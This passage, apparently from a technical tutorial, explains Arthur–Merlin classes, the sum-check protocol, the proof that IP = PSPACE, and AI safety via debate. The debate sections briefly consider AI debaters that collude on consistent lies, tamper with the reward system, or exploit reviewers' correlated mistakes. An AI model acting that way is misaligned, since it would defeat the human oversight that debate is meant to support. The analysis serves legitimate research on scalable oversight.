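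Public coins also make a proof easier to pass on to others. Babai and Moran suggest that if everyone trusted a published random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, it could replace Arthur's opening message. Later readers could then check Merlin's recorded reply. A later section covers a related cryptographic technique, in which a hash function supplies the coins.

### Why a constant number of messages collapses to two

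Let AM[k] be the class of languages with a k-message public-coin proof in which Arthur moves first, so AM is AM[2]. For every constant k ≥ 2, AM[k] equals AM. Babai and Moran prove this collapse theorem by swapping adjacent messages.

Suppose Merlin sends w₁, Arthur replies with r, and Merlin ends with w₂. To remove a message, Arthur opens with m independent strings r₁, …, rₘ. Merlin replies with a single w₁ for all of them and a separate w₂ for each. Arthur accepts if Merlin wins at least half of the m resulting games.

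If the claim is false, we can assume after some repetition that Merlin wins a single game with probability at most 1/16, whichever w₁ he sends. For a fixed w₁, he then wins at least half of the m games with probability at most 2ᵐ · (1/16)^(m/2) = 2⁻ᵐ. If w₁ has s bits, there are 2ˢ choices, so with m = 2s the chance that any of them works is at most 2⁻ˢ, and the protocol needs only two messages instead of three.

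Each swap multiplies the conversation's length by a polynomial factor. The product of a constant number of such factors is still polynomial, but the product of polynomially many can be exponential. Babai and Moran partly avoid this by letting Arthur pick one of the m games at random and continue only that one. Their speedup theorem halves the number of messages, so AM[2t] = AM[t] for any t ≥ 2, even if t grows with the input. Applying it a constant number of times can divide a polynomial number of messages by any constant, but does not reduce it to two.

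### No errors on true claims

Arthur can also avoid ever rejecting the honest prover. Wu gives the argument for MA. Suppose r has ℓ bits and Arthur has repeated the protocol until the error is at most 1/(3ℓ). Merlin sends w together with ℓ strings, called shifts. Arthur picks r at random and, for each shift, makes a new string by flipping the bits of r where the shift has a 1. He accepts if V accepts w with at least one of these new strings.

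If the claim is true, a randomly chosen list fails for a given r with probability at most (1/(3ℓ))^ℓ, which is less than 2^(−ℓ). Some list therefore works for all 2^ℓ values of r, and Merlin sends that one. If the claim is false, each shifted string is still uniformly random, so Arthur accepts with probability at most ℓ · 1/(3ℓ) = 1/3. In AM, Merlin sends the shifts before Arthur's toss, and the collapse theorem then removes the extra message.

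### The polynomial hierarchy

Perfect completeness makes it easy to see how large AM can be relative to the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP by adding quantifiers. The hierarchy's first level consists of NP and coNP, the class of languages whose "no" answers have short witnesses. At the second level, a language L is in Σ₂ if x is in L exactly when there is some y such that, for every z, (x, y, z) passes a polynomial-time check. Π₂ reverses the quantifiers, so that for every y there must be some z that passes the check. Higher levels add more alternations, and the hierarchy lies within PSPACE. Theorists expect each level to be larger than the one below.

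AM lies in Π₂. With perfect completeness, if x is in L, then for every r some w makes V accept. If x is not in L, then for most r no w makes V accept. So x is in L exactly when for every r some w makes V accept, which is a Π₂ statement.

AM is unlikely to contain coNP, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, as Boppana, Håstad and Zachos first proved. Suppose AM did contain coNP, and take any language in Σ₂. Merlin could send y, and he and Arthur could then use an AM protocol to verify that every z passes the check, since that is a coNP statement. This takes three messages, which can be reduced to two, so Σ₂ would lie in AM and hence in Π₂, which collapses the hierarchy. The result is evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. If it were, graph non-isomorphism would be coNP-complete, and since non-isomorphism is in AM, AM would contain coNP.

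The theorem IP = PSPACE, which the next section proves with a public-coin protocol, shows that AM[poly], the class for polynomially many messages, contains all of PSPACE, including coNP. In 1988, before this was known, Babai and Moran thought it plausible that AM[poly] does not contain coNP, and every natural example they knew in AM[poly] was already in AM. The notation makes the difference in message count easy to miss because, as Arora and Barak remark, AM by itself stands for two messages, whereas IP by itself stands for polynomially many.

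### A plan and its justification as Merlin's message

Debate papers use MA to describe the kind of problem that a debate should settle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines MA^𝒪, which is the same as MA except that the checking machine M can also query an oracle 𝒪 that represents human judgement. In Merlin–Arthur classifiers, which a later section covers, the name refers to a machine-learning method instead.

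Here w is a plan proposed by an AI system, together with a long argument that the plan will work. M stands for a complete review, in which people judge every step. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and wants a plan for answering the question, a justification of the plan, and its execution. The plan and justification form w. M checks each step of the justification and then carries out the plan, asking people whenever a step requires judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

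Such a review takes polynomially many human judgments, which is far too many in practice. MA^𝒪 therefore describes what people could verify with enough time, and debate is a separate protocol for reaching the same verdict with fewer judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can use a constant number of human judgments, however long the review, if small shifts in people's answers have only a limited effect on the review's outcome. A later section explains the protocol.

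The soundness condition of MA^𝒪 is partly an assumption about people. For a question x outside L, every plan and justification must have less than a 1/3 probability of passing the full review. If a wrong but persuasive justification would convince reviewers more than two thirds of the time, x is in L by definition, and a debate that decides L correctly will accept it. Repeating the review may not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model each human answer as an independent random draw, but if reviewers' mistakes are correlated, as AISI warns, a justification that exploits a shared mistake can pass every time.

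## The sum-check protocol and the proof that IP = PSPACE

For several years after 1985, most theorists thought that interactive proofs were little more powerful than NP proofs. According to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), they did not expect coNP-complete languages to have interactive proofs. Two emails in December 1989 overturned this view. On the 13th, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced a protocol for a counting problem that is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. On the 26th, Adi Shamir announced that IP equals PSPACE. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), Babai suspects that more than a dozen people were working feverishly on the problem in the two weeks between.

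*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) shows that the proofs a verifier can check in polynomial time, when it can flip coins and exchange messages with a prover, are "exactly those proofs that can be generated with polynomial space". The harder part is showing that every language in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The method turns logic into algebra, and is easiest to see in the problem of counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

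### From formulas to polynomials

Arithmetization replaces a logical formula with a polynomial that has the same value whenever every variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true).

| Formula | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | a·b |
| a or b | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals a + b − ab |

The last line holds because "a or b" is false only when a and b are both false. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃).

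The first bracket becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the second becomes 1 − x₁ + x₁x₃, so the whole formula becomes

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

The formula has four satisfying assignments. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ can be anything. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can be anything. g is 1 at these four points and 0 at the other four combinations of zeros and ones, so the sum of g over all eight is 4, the number of satisfying assignments.

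Unlike the formula, g also has values at points such as (5, 7, 10), where it equals (−23)·46 = −1058. These values have no logical meaning, but the verifier will use them to catch a cheating prover. The verifier can compute them quickly because it doesn't need to multiply out the brackets, and g written as a product is about as long as the formula.

All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101. Numbers wrap around after 100, so −1058 is the same as 53 (−1058 + 11·101 = 53). The numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, so one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. Working modulo a prime also keeps the numbers short. The prime has to exceed the largest possible count, which is 8 here, since otherwise a false count could equal the true one modulo the prime. Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) uses a prime above 2ⁿ for n variables.

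### Different polynomials rarely agree

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that a nonzero polynomial f, in any number of variables, equals zero at a random point. If f has total degree d over a field, and we draw each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S of field elements, this probability is at most d/|S|. The random-number test for formulas in the first section uses this lemma.

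Sum-check needs the lemma only for one variable, where it reduces to the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. To prove this, suppose a is a root of f. Then X − a divides f, so f(X) = (X − a)·h(X), where h has degree d − 1. If b is another root of f, then (b − a)·h(b) = 0. Since b − a is nonzero and a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is, b must be a root of h. So f has at most one more root than h. We can repeat this with h, and after at most d steps we reach a polynomial with no roots, because each step lowers the degree by one and a nonzero constant has no roots. Therefore f has at most d roots.

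Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial whose roots are the points of agreement. The modulus should be prime because this bound can fail otherwise. Modulo 6, for example, the product of 2 and 3 is zero, and X² − X has four roots (0, 1, 3 and 4) despite its degree of 2.

### Sum-check on a formula with four solutions

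Suppose a prover claims that the values of g over all combinations of zeros and ones add up to K. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, far too many for the verifier to add up. The sum-check protocol gets rid of one variable per round. Let v₀ = K, and let dᵢ be the degree of g in the variable xᵢ. Round i goes as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial gᵢ(X) in one variable. The honest prover computes it by setting x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ to the verifier's earlier challenges, leaving xᵢ free as X, and adding up g over all zeros and ones for the remaining variables.
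2. The verifier checks that gᵢ has degree at most dᵢ and that gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) = vᵢ₋₁. If not, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random field element rᵢ as its challenge, sends it to the prover, and sets vᵢ = gᵢ(rᵢ).

After the last round, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result equals vₙ.

In the example, adding over both values of x₂ turns the first bracket of g into 1 + X, and adding over both values of x₃ turns the second into 2 − X. The honest prover's first message is the product, 2 + X − X². If the verifier's challenges happen to be 5, 7 and 10, the conversation continues like this:

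| Round | Claimed sum | Prover sends | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | −18 |
| 2 | −18 | −15 + 12X | −15 − 3 = −18 | 7 | 69 |
| 3 | 69 | 92 − 115X | 92 − 23 = 69 | 10 | −1058, or 53 modulo 101 |

The verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) itself and also gets 53, so it accepts. The honest prover passes whatever the challenges are, because each check compares two ways of writing the same sum, so completeness is 1. The protocol is public-coin because the verifier sends only random field elements.

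### A prover who claims five

Now let a prover claim that the formula has five satisfying assignments. The honest first message would fail immediately, because 2 + 2 is not 5. The prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 2 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. A good choice is 2 + 3X − 2X², which agrees with the honest message at two points, X = 0 and X = 2, the most that two different polynomials of degree 2 allow. With the same challenges as before, the prover can keep up appearances until the end:

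| Round | Claimed sum | True sum | Prover sends | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 3X − 2X² | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 | −33 |
| 2 | −33 | −18 | −15 − 3X | −15 − 18 = −33 | 7 | −36 |
| 3 | −36 | 69 | 92 − 220X | 92 − 128 = −36 | 10 | −2108, or 13 modulo 101 |

The verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) = 53, which is not 13, and rejects. The prover passed the check in every round, but each round left it with another false claim, and the verifier could check the last one without the prover's help.

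This prover would have escaped if the first challenge had been 0 or 2, because the false polynomial equals the true one at those points and the prover could have played honestly from then on. The polynomials in rounds 2 and 3 have degree 1, so only one challenge in each round would have let the prover escape. The overall chance of escape is 1 − (99/101)·(100/101)², or about 3.91%, and no strategy for this false claim does better.

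The general bound follows in the same way. If the claim at the start of round i is false, the true polynomial fails the check, so the prover must send another one. That polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than dᵢ points, and the random challenge hits one of them with probability at most dᵢ/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Otherwise the next claim is false too. Adding up the chances over all rounds gives the bound in Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, a set of lecture slides:

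soundness error ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/|F|.

Here the degrees are 2, 1 and 1, so the error is at most 4/101, or 3.96%. In a field of size 2⁶¹, it would be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Thirteen runs modulo 101 would give a similar bound, but they would take more messages than one run in the larger field.

The order of the messages is essential, as in all public-coin protocols. If the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 25 + 57X − X². Modulo 101, this polynomial passes the check for a count of five and agrees with the honest polynomial at X = 5, so the prover would be certain to win.

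The verifier uses challenges like 5 and 7, even though the formula only makes sense for 0 and 1, because a cheating prover could easily survive challenges drawn from 0 and 1 alone. The cheating prover above splits its claim of five into two assignments with x₁ false, which is correct, and three with x₁ true, which is not. A challenge of 0 would leave it with a true claim. If the prover hides the error in a single branch each time, the verifier has to pick that branch in every round, which happens with probability only 2⁻ⁿ for n variables. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 20*, explains that a low-degree polynomial that is wrong at one point is wrong almost everywhere, so a random point of a large field is very likely to expose the error.

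The argument also depends on exact arithmetic, but most numerical software, including machine learning software, rounds its results. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, generalizes the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately equal to a given value. The verifier tolerates an error of δ in each check. The guarantee gets stronger as the error in the prover's initial claim grows relative to δ, so it is weak against claims that are nearly right.

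### Proving that no solution exists

A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it has zero satisfying assignments, so the prover can prove unsatisfiability by running sum-check with K = 0. This gives an interactive proof for every language in coNP. To check that the Facebook network from the first section contains no group of 300 mutual friends, both parties can translate the problem into a 3-SAT formula and run sum-check on it.

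For example, in a formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets of three variables each, variables appear 1,200 times. Each appearance raises the degree in its variable by at most one, so the degrees add up to at most 1,200. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the soundness error is below 10⁻²⁷. The protocol takes 100 rounds, and the prover sends at most 1,300 coefficients in total. Checking every assignment would take about 10³⁰ evaluations.

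Katz first treats unsatisfiability by itself with a simpler translation, in which "or" becomes ordinary addition, so a true bracket has a positive value, not necessarily 1. The sum is still zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, but it no longer always equals the number of satisfying assignments. The sum can also be larger, so the prime has to exceed 2ⁿ·3ᵐ, where m is the number of brackets.

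Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time machine that can obtain such counts can decide every language in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends well beyond coNP. Because a verifier can check the counts, all of these languages have interactive proofs. Lund and colleagues originally proved this with a different counting problem, the permanent. The permanent of a square matrix has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. If the entries are zeros and ones, it counts the ways to pair each row with a different column so that the entry where they meet is always 1.

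Their protocol starts from the rule that the permanent of an N-by-N matrix is a weighted sum of N permanents of smaller matrices. The prover states all N values, and if the original claim was false, at least one of them must be false too. The verifier doesn't know which, so it merges the claims two at a time. For matrices C and D, it asks the prover for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. This polynomial has degree at most N and gives the permanent of C at x = 0 and of D at x = 1. The verifier checks both values against the prover's claims and substitutes a random number for x, which leaves a claim about a single matrix. If either claim was false, the merged claim is very likely false too. After fewer than N² steps only a 1-by-1 matrix remains, and the verifier can read off its permanent. The error is below N³/p for a prime p greater than N!, which for N = 10 is less than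 0.03%.

These results are consistent with the evidence from the previous section that coNP is not in AM, because AM allows only a constant number of messages, while sum-check takes one round per variable. Lund and colleagues note that their protocol was the first known interactive proof that appeared to need an unbounded number of rounds.

### Quantifiers and exploding degrees

To show that IP contains PSPACE, we need an interactive proof for one PSPACE-complete problem. The standard choice is TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is true when each of its variables has a "for all" or "there exists" quantifier. A polynomial-space machine can decide TQBF by trying both values of each variable in turn and reusing its memory.

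Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that every other problem in PSPACE reduces to TQBF. They expressed "the machine gets from state A to state B within 2ᵗ steps" as "there exists a midpoint M such that, for both pairs (A, M) and (M, B), the machine gets from the first state to the second within 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps". Because "for both pairs" covers the two halves with one copy of the shorter statement, the formula grows only modestly each time t increases by one. A polynomial-space machine runs for at most exponentially many steps, so t stays polynomial.

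Quantifiers have a natural arithmetization. Let P be a polynomial that represents a formula with a variable y, and let P₀ and P₁ be P with y set to 0 and to 1, respectively.

- "For all y" becomes the product P₀·P₁, since both versions must be true.
- "There exists y" becomes 1 − (1 − P₀)(1 − P₁), since at least one must be true.

For example, take the statement that for all x there exists y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y). It is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. The formula becomes

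P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy),

with P(x, 0) = x and P(x, 1) = 1 − x. "There exists y" turns this into 1 − (1 − x)·x = 1 − x + x². That polynomial equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so "for all x" gives 1·1 = 1, meaning true.

If we run sum-check on this expression, with these products in place of the sums, the degree can become too high for the verifier to handle, because multiplying polynomials increases the degree while adding them does not. In the example, x and 1 − x have degree 1, but "there exists y" combined them into a polynomial of degree 2. Each further quantifier can double the degree again. Katz calculates that, for a formula with n variables and m brackets, the polynomial in the first message could have degree 2ⁿ·3m. The honest prover would have to send exponentially many coefficients, which a polynomial-time verifier could not read.

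### Keeping the degree low

Shamir solved this problem by rewriting the formula to make it "simple". *Worksheet 3* (SLMath, 2023) defines a quantified formula as simple if at most one "for all" stands between any occurrence of a variable and its quantifier. After each "for all", Shamir gives the earlier variables new names and adds the condition that each new variable equals the old one. Babai puts the new formula's length at no more than about the square of the original's length.

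In that version, "there exists" becomes a plain sum, so the value of a true formula can be doubly exponential. The prover therefore starts by naming a prime that does not divide the value. This choice doesn't help a cheating prover, since the value of a false formula is zero modulo every prime.

Alexander Shen found a simpler way, which most courses now teach. The polynomials only have to match the logic at 0 and 1, where x² = x, so higher powers of a variable are unnecessary. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, writes the linearization operator for a variable x as

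(Lₓf)(x) = (1 − x)·f(0) + x·f(1),

with any other variables left as they are. The result agrees with f at x = 0 and x = 1 but has degree at most 1 in x. Applied to 1 − x + x², it gives the constant 1.

Before applying each quantifier, we linearize every variable that is still free. The example statement then becomes

∀x Lₓ ∃y Lₓ L_y P(x, y) = 1,

where ∀x and ∃y stand for the two operations on polynomials above. The prover and the verifier remove these five operators from left to right, one per round. In each round the prover sends the polynomial that the leftmost operator acts on, with all variables but one set to the current challenges. The verifier applies the operator to it and compares the result with the current claim. Here is a complete run by an honest prover:

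| Operator removed | Prover sends | Verifier's check | New challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x | 1 | 1·1 = 1 | x = 5 | 1 |
| Lₓ | 1 − X + X² | (1 − 5)·1 + 5·1 = 1 | x = 7 | 43 |
| ∃y | 7 − 13Y | 1 − (1 − 7)(1 + 6) = 43 | y = 3 | −32 |
| Lₓ | 3 − 5X | (1 − 7)·3 + 7·(−2) = −32 | x = 2 | −7 |
| L_y | 2 − 5Y + 2Y² | (1 − 3)·2 + 3·(−1) = −7 | y = 4 | 14 |

Finally, the verifier computes P(2, 4) = (2 + 4 − 8)(1 − 8) = 14 and accepts. In a linearization round, the verifier uses the old challenge to check the new polynomial and then draws a new challenge to replace it. In the second round, for instance, the verifier uses x = 5 and then draws x = 7.

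Soundness works as it did for counting. If a claim is false, the prover can pass the check only by sending a wrong polynomial. A random challenge then leads to another false claim unless it hits one of the few points where the wrong and correct polynomials agree. The polynomials have degree 1 in the quantifier rounds, up to 3m in the last n rounds, which linearize the original formula, and at most 2 in the other linearization rounds. Katz adds up these degrees to get a soundness error of at most (3mn + n²)/q for a field of size q. With 100 variables, 400 brackets and a field of size 2⁶¹, the error is below 10⁻¹³, and the protocol takes 5,150 rounds. The true value is always 0 or 1, so the prime doesn't have to exceed a large count.

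Every language in PSPACE therefore has a public-coin interactive proof in which the verifier never rejects the honest prover, and the argument does not use Goldwasser and Sipser's hashing method.

### Why IP is no larger than PSPACE

The other direction was known earlier and needs no algebra. Given a verifier V and an input x, a polynomial-space machine can calculate the highest probability with which any prover can make V accept. Think of the conversation as a game tree in which each node is a possible history of messages. The machine gives each node a value, working back from the ends of the conversations:

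- At the end of a conversation, the value is 1 if V accepts and 0 if it rejects.
- Where the prover speaks next, the value is the maximum over all possible messages, because the best prover picks the best one.
- Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.

The value at the root is the best prover's chance of success. The input x is in L if this value is at least 2/3 and not in L if it is at most 1/3. The tree has exponentially many nodes, but the machine can explore it one branch at a time, storing only the current history and a running total for each of the polynomially many levels.

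If V keeps some coins private, the messages alone may not determine whether it accepts. The machine then goes through all of V's coin strings, keeps those that fit the history, and uses the fraction that lead to acceptance as the value. In the private-coin graph protocol, for example, either reply has value 1/2 if the two graphs are isomorphic, which matches the protocol's soundness error.

The prover can use the same calculation to choose its messages. An optimal prover can follow the branch with the highest value at each turn, which takes only polynomial space. The "unlimited computing power" in the definition of IP therefore gives the prover no advantage over polynomial space.

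### What the theorem does not provide

IP = PSPACE does not prove that interactive proofs are more powerful than NP witnesses, because nobody has ruled out that NP equals PSPACE.

A more practical limitation is the honest prover's running time. Polynomial space allows exponential time, and the honest prover uses it. In sum-check, the prover adds up g over exponentially many assignments, so a formula with 100 variables requires about 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations. According to Kalai, proving the result of a computation that takes T steps and S bits of memory with Shamir's protocol takes the prover at least 2^(S·log T) steps. For a program that runs for a million steps in 1,000 bits of memory, this bound is roughly 2^20,000 steps. A later section covers protocols whose honest prover is efficient.

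The prover may also have to solve harder problems than the one in question. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, the honest prover in sum-check has to count satisfying assignments, which is probably much harder than deciding whether any exist. Lund and colleagues asked whether some other protocol could work with a prover that only answers questions about satisfiability. For the permanent, the honest prover only has to compute other permanents. A verifier can therefore check an untrusted program's answer for the permanent of a particular matrix by using the program as the prover. This check doesn't show that the program is correct on other matrices.

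Finally, the verifier needs the formula itself. In the example, the verifier finished sum-check by computing g(5, 7, 10), which it could do only because it could turn each "and", "or" and "not" into arithmetic. It couldn't have done this with a black box that only evaluates the formula at zeros and ones. A later section explains why IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles. Debate also reaches PSPACE, but there two competing provers choose the values of the quantified variables, and the judge evaluates the formula only at zeros and ones.

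## Debate between two competing provers

In sum-check, the verifier uses random numbers to catch a lying prover. In debate, a second prover tries to catch the lie and wins by exposing it. In the game Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater can gain only what the other loses.

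Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible debates, instead of listing all the advantages of both places. If both sides argue as well as possible, the end of that line settles the question. The debaters can also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

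### From quantified formulas to debates

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and give the debaters unlimited computing power. H alone can decide the languages in P, and one statement x from Alice extends this to NP. If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when there exists an x such that H accepts for all y. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further statement adds a quantifier and a level. With polynomially many statements, debate decides exactly the languages in PSPACE.

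The proof only has to cover TQBF, the PSPACE-complete problem from the previous section. All parties translate the question into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice argues that the formula is true, and Bob argues that it is false. They go through the variables from left to right. Alice chooses 0 or 1 for each "there exists" variable, and Bob chooses for each "for all" variable. The judge then evaluates the formula at the chosen values, and Alice wins if it is true.

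The side that is right at the start can win because it can stay right after every choice, until no quantifiers are left and the judge can see the answer. While the remaining formula is true, there are two cases. If the next quantifier is "there exists", at least one value keeps the formula true, and Alice can pick that value. If it is "for all", both values keep the formula true, so Bob cannot make it false. When the remaining formula is false, the roles are reversed, and Bob can always keep it false.

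In the earlier example, "for all x there exists y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", Bob sets x, then Alice sets y to the opposite value and wins. If the quantifiers are swapped, Alice has to set y first. Bob then copies her value, which makes one of the two brackets false, and he wins.

Debate can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a polynomial-space machine can evaluate the whole game. The machine explores the tree of possible debates, as it did for interactive proofs, taking the maximum value at Alice's turns and the minimum at Bob's.

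This theorem is much older than the debate proposal. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) studies machines that can branch into several continuations at each step. In an "existential" state, the machine accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and in a "universal" state only if all of them do. The languages such machines can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes the same model as two unbounded players who argue before a polynomial-time referee. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems to play this game in front of people.

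Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian (1997) studied a different model, in which the referee exchanges private messages with each prover. Kol and Raz (2014) report in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* that the class of problems this model can decide is PSPACE with one round and EXP with polynomially many rounds.

### Counting primes by halving the range

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the prime-counting problem from the first section. The best algorithm they cite for counting the primes of up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

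Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are really 18. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count for the next round.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob picks |
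|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 51 |

Alice has now committed to 51 being prime. The judge tests 51, finds that it equals 3·17, and declares Bob the winner. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the judge needs 100 additions and one primality test. If Alice gives the true total and splits it correctly each time, Bob has no wrong count to pick, so she wins.

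Catching Alice's lie depends on Bob choosing a half with a false count in every round. Had he picked 0–31 in the first round, where Alice's count of 11 is correct, she could have told the truth from then on, and the judge would have accepted her false total. A judge who picked halves at random would find this lie with probability only 1/64, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 100-bit numbers.

The halving method also works for a long simulation, but only if the simulation is deterministic. Alice gives the final result and the state halfway through, Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they continue until only one step is in dispute. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

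### Debate and IP = PSPACE side by side

| | Interactive proof | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Provers | One | Two, with opposite goals |
| Who challenges the claim | The verifier, with random field elements | The opponent, with chosen values of 0 or 1 |
| Verifier's coin tosses | Essential, since without them one prover reaches only NP | None |
| Algebra | The formula becomes a polynomial over a finite field | None |
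| Final check | The polynomial at a random point | The formula at zeros and ones |
| Error | Small but above zero | Zero if the side that is right plays optimally |
| Who must be honest for a false claim to fail | Nobody except the verifier | The opponent, who must also be capable |

Feigenbaum's survey describes a model between debate and interactive proofs, Christos Papadimitriou's "games against nature", in which Bob only tosses coins. The referee must accept a true claim with probability at least 1/2 and a false claim with probability below 1/2. These games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, but the two probabilities can be too close to tell apart with any feasible number of repetitions. Arthur–Merlin games require a gap, such as 2/3 against 1/3, and can still decide every problem in PSPACE. A public-coin interactive proof is therefore like a debate in which Bob's moves are random.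 On the original formula, random moves may almost never hit the one choice that refutes Alice, but arithmetization changes the game so that nearly every choice refutes her.

Unlike sum-check, the quantifier game works just as well if a black box, such as human judgement, supplies the formula's value. A later section explains why.

### Who has to be honest

In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol by two honest strategies, A for "yes" and B for "no", together with a verifier V. Let c and s be probabilities with c > 1/2 > s. The protocol decides L if:

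- Completeness: for every x in L and every strategy B\*, Pr[V accepts x after A debates B\*] ≥ c.
- Soundness: for every x not in L and every strategy A\*, Pr[V accepts x after A\* debates B] ≤ s.

With one prover, the soundness bound holds for every possible prover. In the debate condition, A\* can be any strategy, but B has to be the strategy that the protocol prescribes. If both debaters depart from their honest strategies, the definition gives no guarantee, because Bob could concede.

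Completeness changes as well. A single honest prover only has to convince the verifier, while A has to win against an opponent who is trying to get a true claim rejected. Completeness and soundness are now symmetric, and each requires honesty only from the debater whose side is right.

No protocol with a deterministic judge can remove the assumption unless NP equals PSPACE. If soundness held for every pair of strategies A\* and B\*, no transcript could make V accept a false claim. An accepting transcript would then be an NP witness, as in interactive proofs with zero soundness error, so debate would decide only languages in NP.

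Kol and Raz explicitly assume that at least one prover follows the protocol. In their example, a customer sends the same computation to two cloud providers and can trust the result if at least one is honest, even without knowing which. The assumption is easier to accept for independent companies than for two copies of one AI system, which may share the same faults.

### Can training supply an honest opponent?

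"Honest" here describes a strategy, not a motive. The case for the assumption is that zero-sum training rewards Bob for refuting Alice's false claims, whether or not he cares about the truth. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, lying is a losing strategy, so training should discourage it.

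They also propose self-play, in which a single network plays both sides. The debaters then have equal ability, and each faces a stronger opponent as the network improves. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and chess. They also suggest showing each debater the other's internal activations, which could make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

The order of the quantifiers matters for training too. The definition above fixes B first and requires it to succeed against every A\*. Under a weaker guarantee, each A\* is defeated by some B, but not necessarily the same one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the stronger version is more stable and tractable to train, because the honest strategy does not depend on what the opponent does.

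The first objection is that the theorem assumes optimal play. In the prime-counting debate, one wrong choice can lose Bob a debate he should have won. If he picks the right half 95% of the time, independently in each round, his chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 99.9% per round, it is about 90%. Repeating the debate doesn't help if he makes the same mistake every time.

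Training may also fail to settle on good play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The debaters could also collude on a consistent set of lies if the judge rewarded both for appearing honest. A zero-sum game removes that incentive, provided the debaters can't tamper with the system that assigns the rewards.

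Unlike a proof with a single prover, debate needs an assumption about how at least one of the AI systems will behave. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models with proper incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful, which "may not be realistic". They look instead for single-prover protocols, covered in a later section. Even equal ability may not be enough, since finding a flaw can take far more computation than hiding one. Zero-sum training is a good reason to hope for a capable opponent, but none of the theorems above shows that it produces one.

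### How little the judge has to read

The judge can skip nearly all of the debate if the opponent is reliable. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide it correctly. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be any length.

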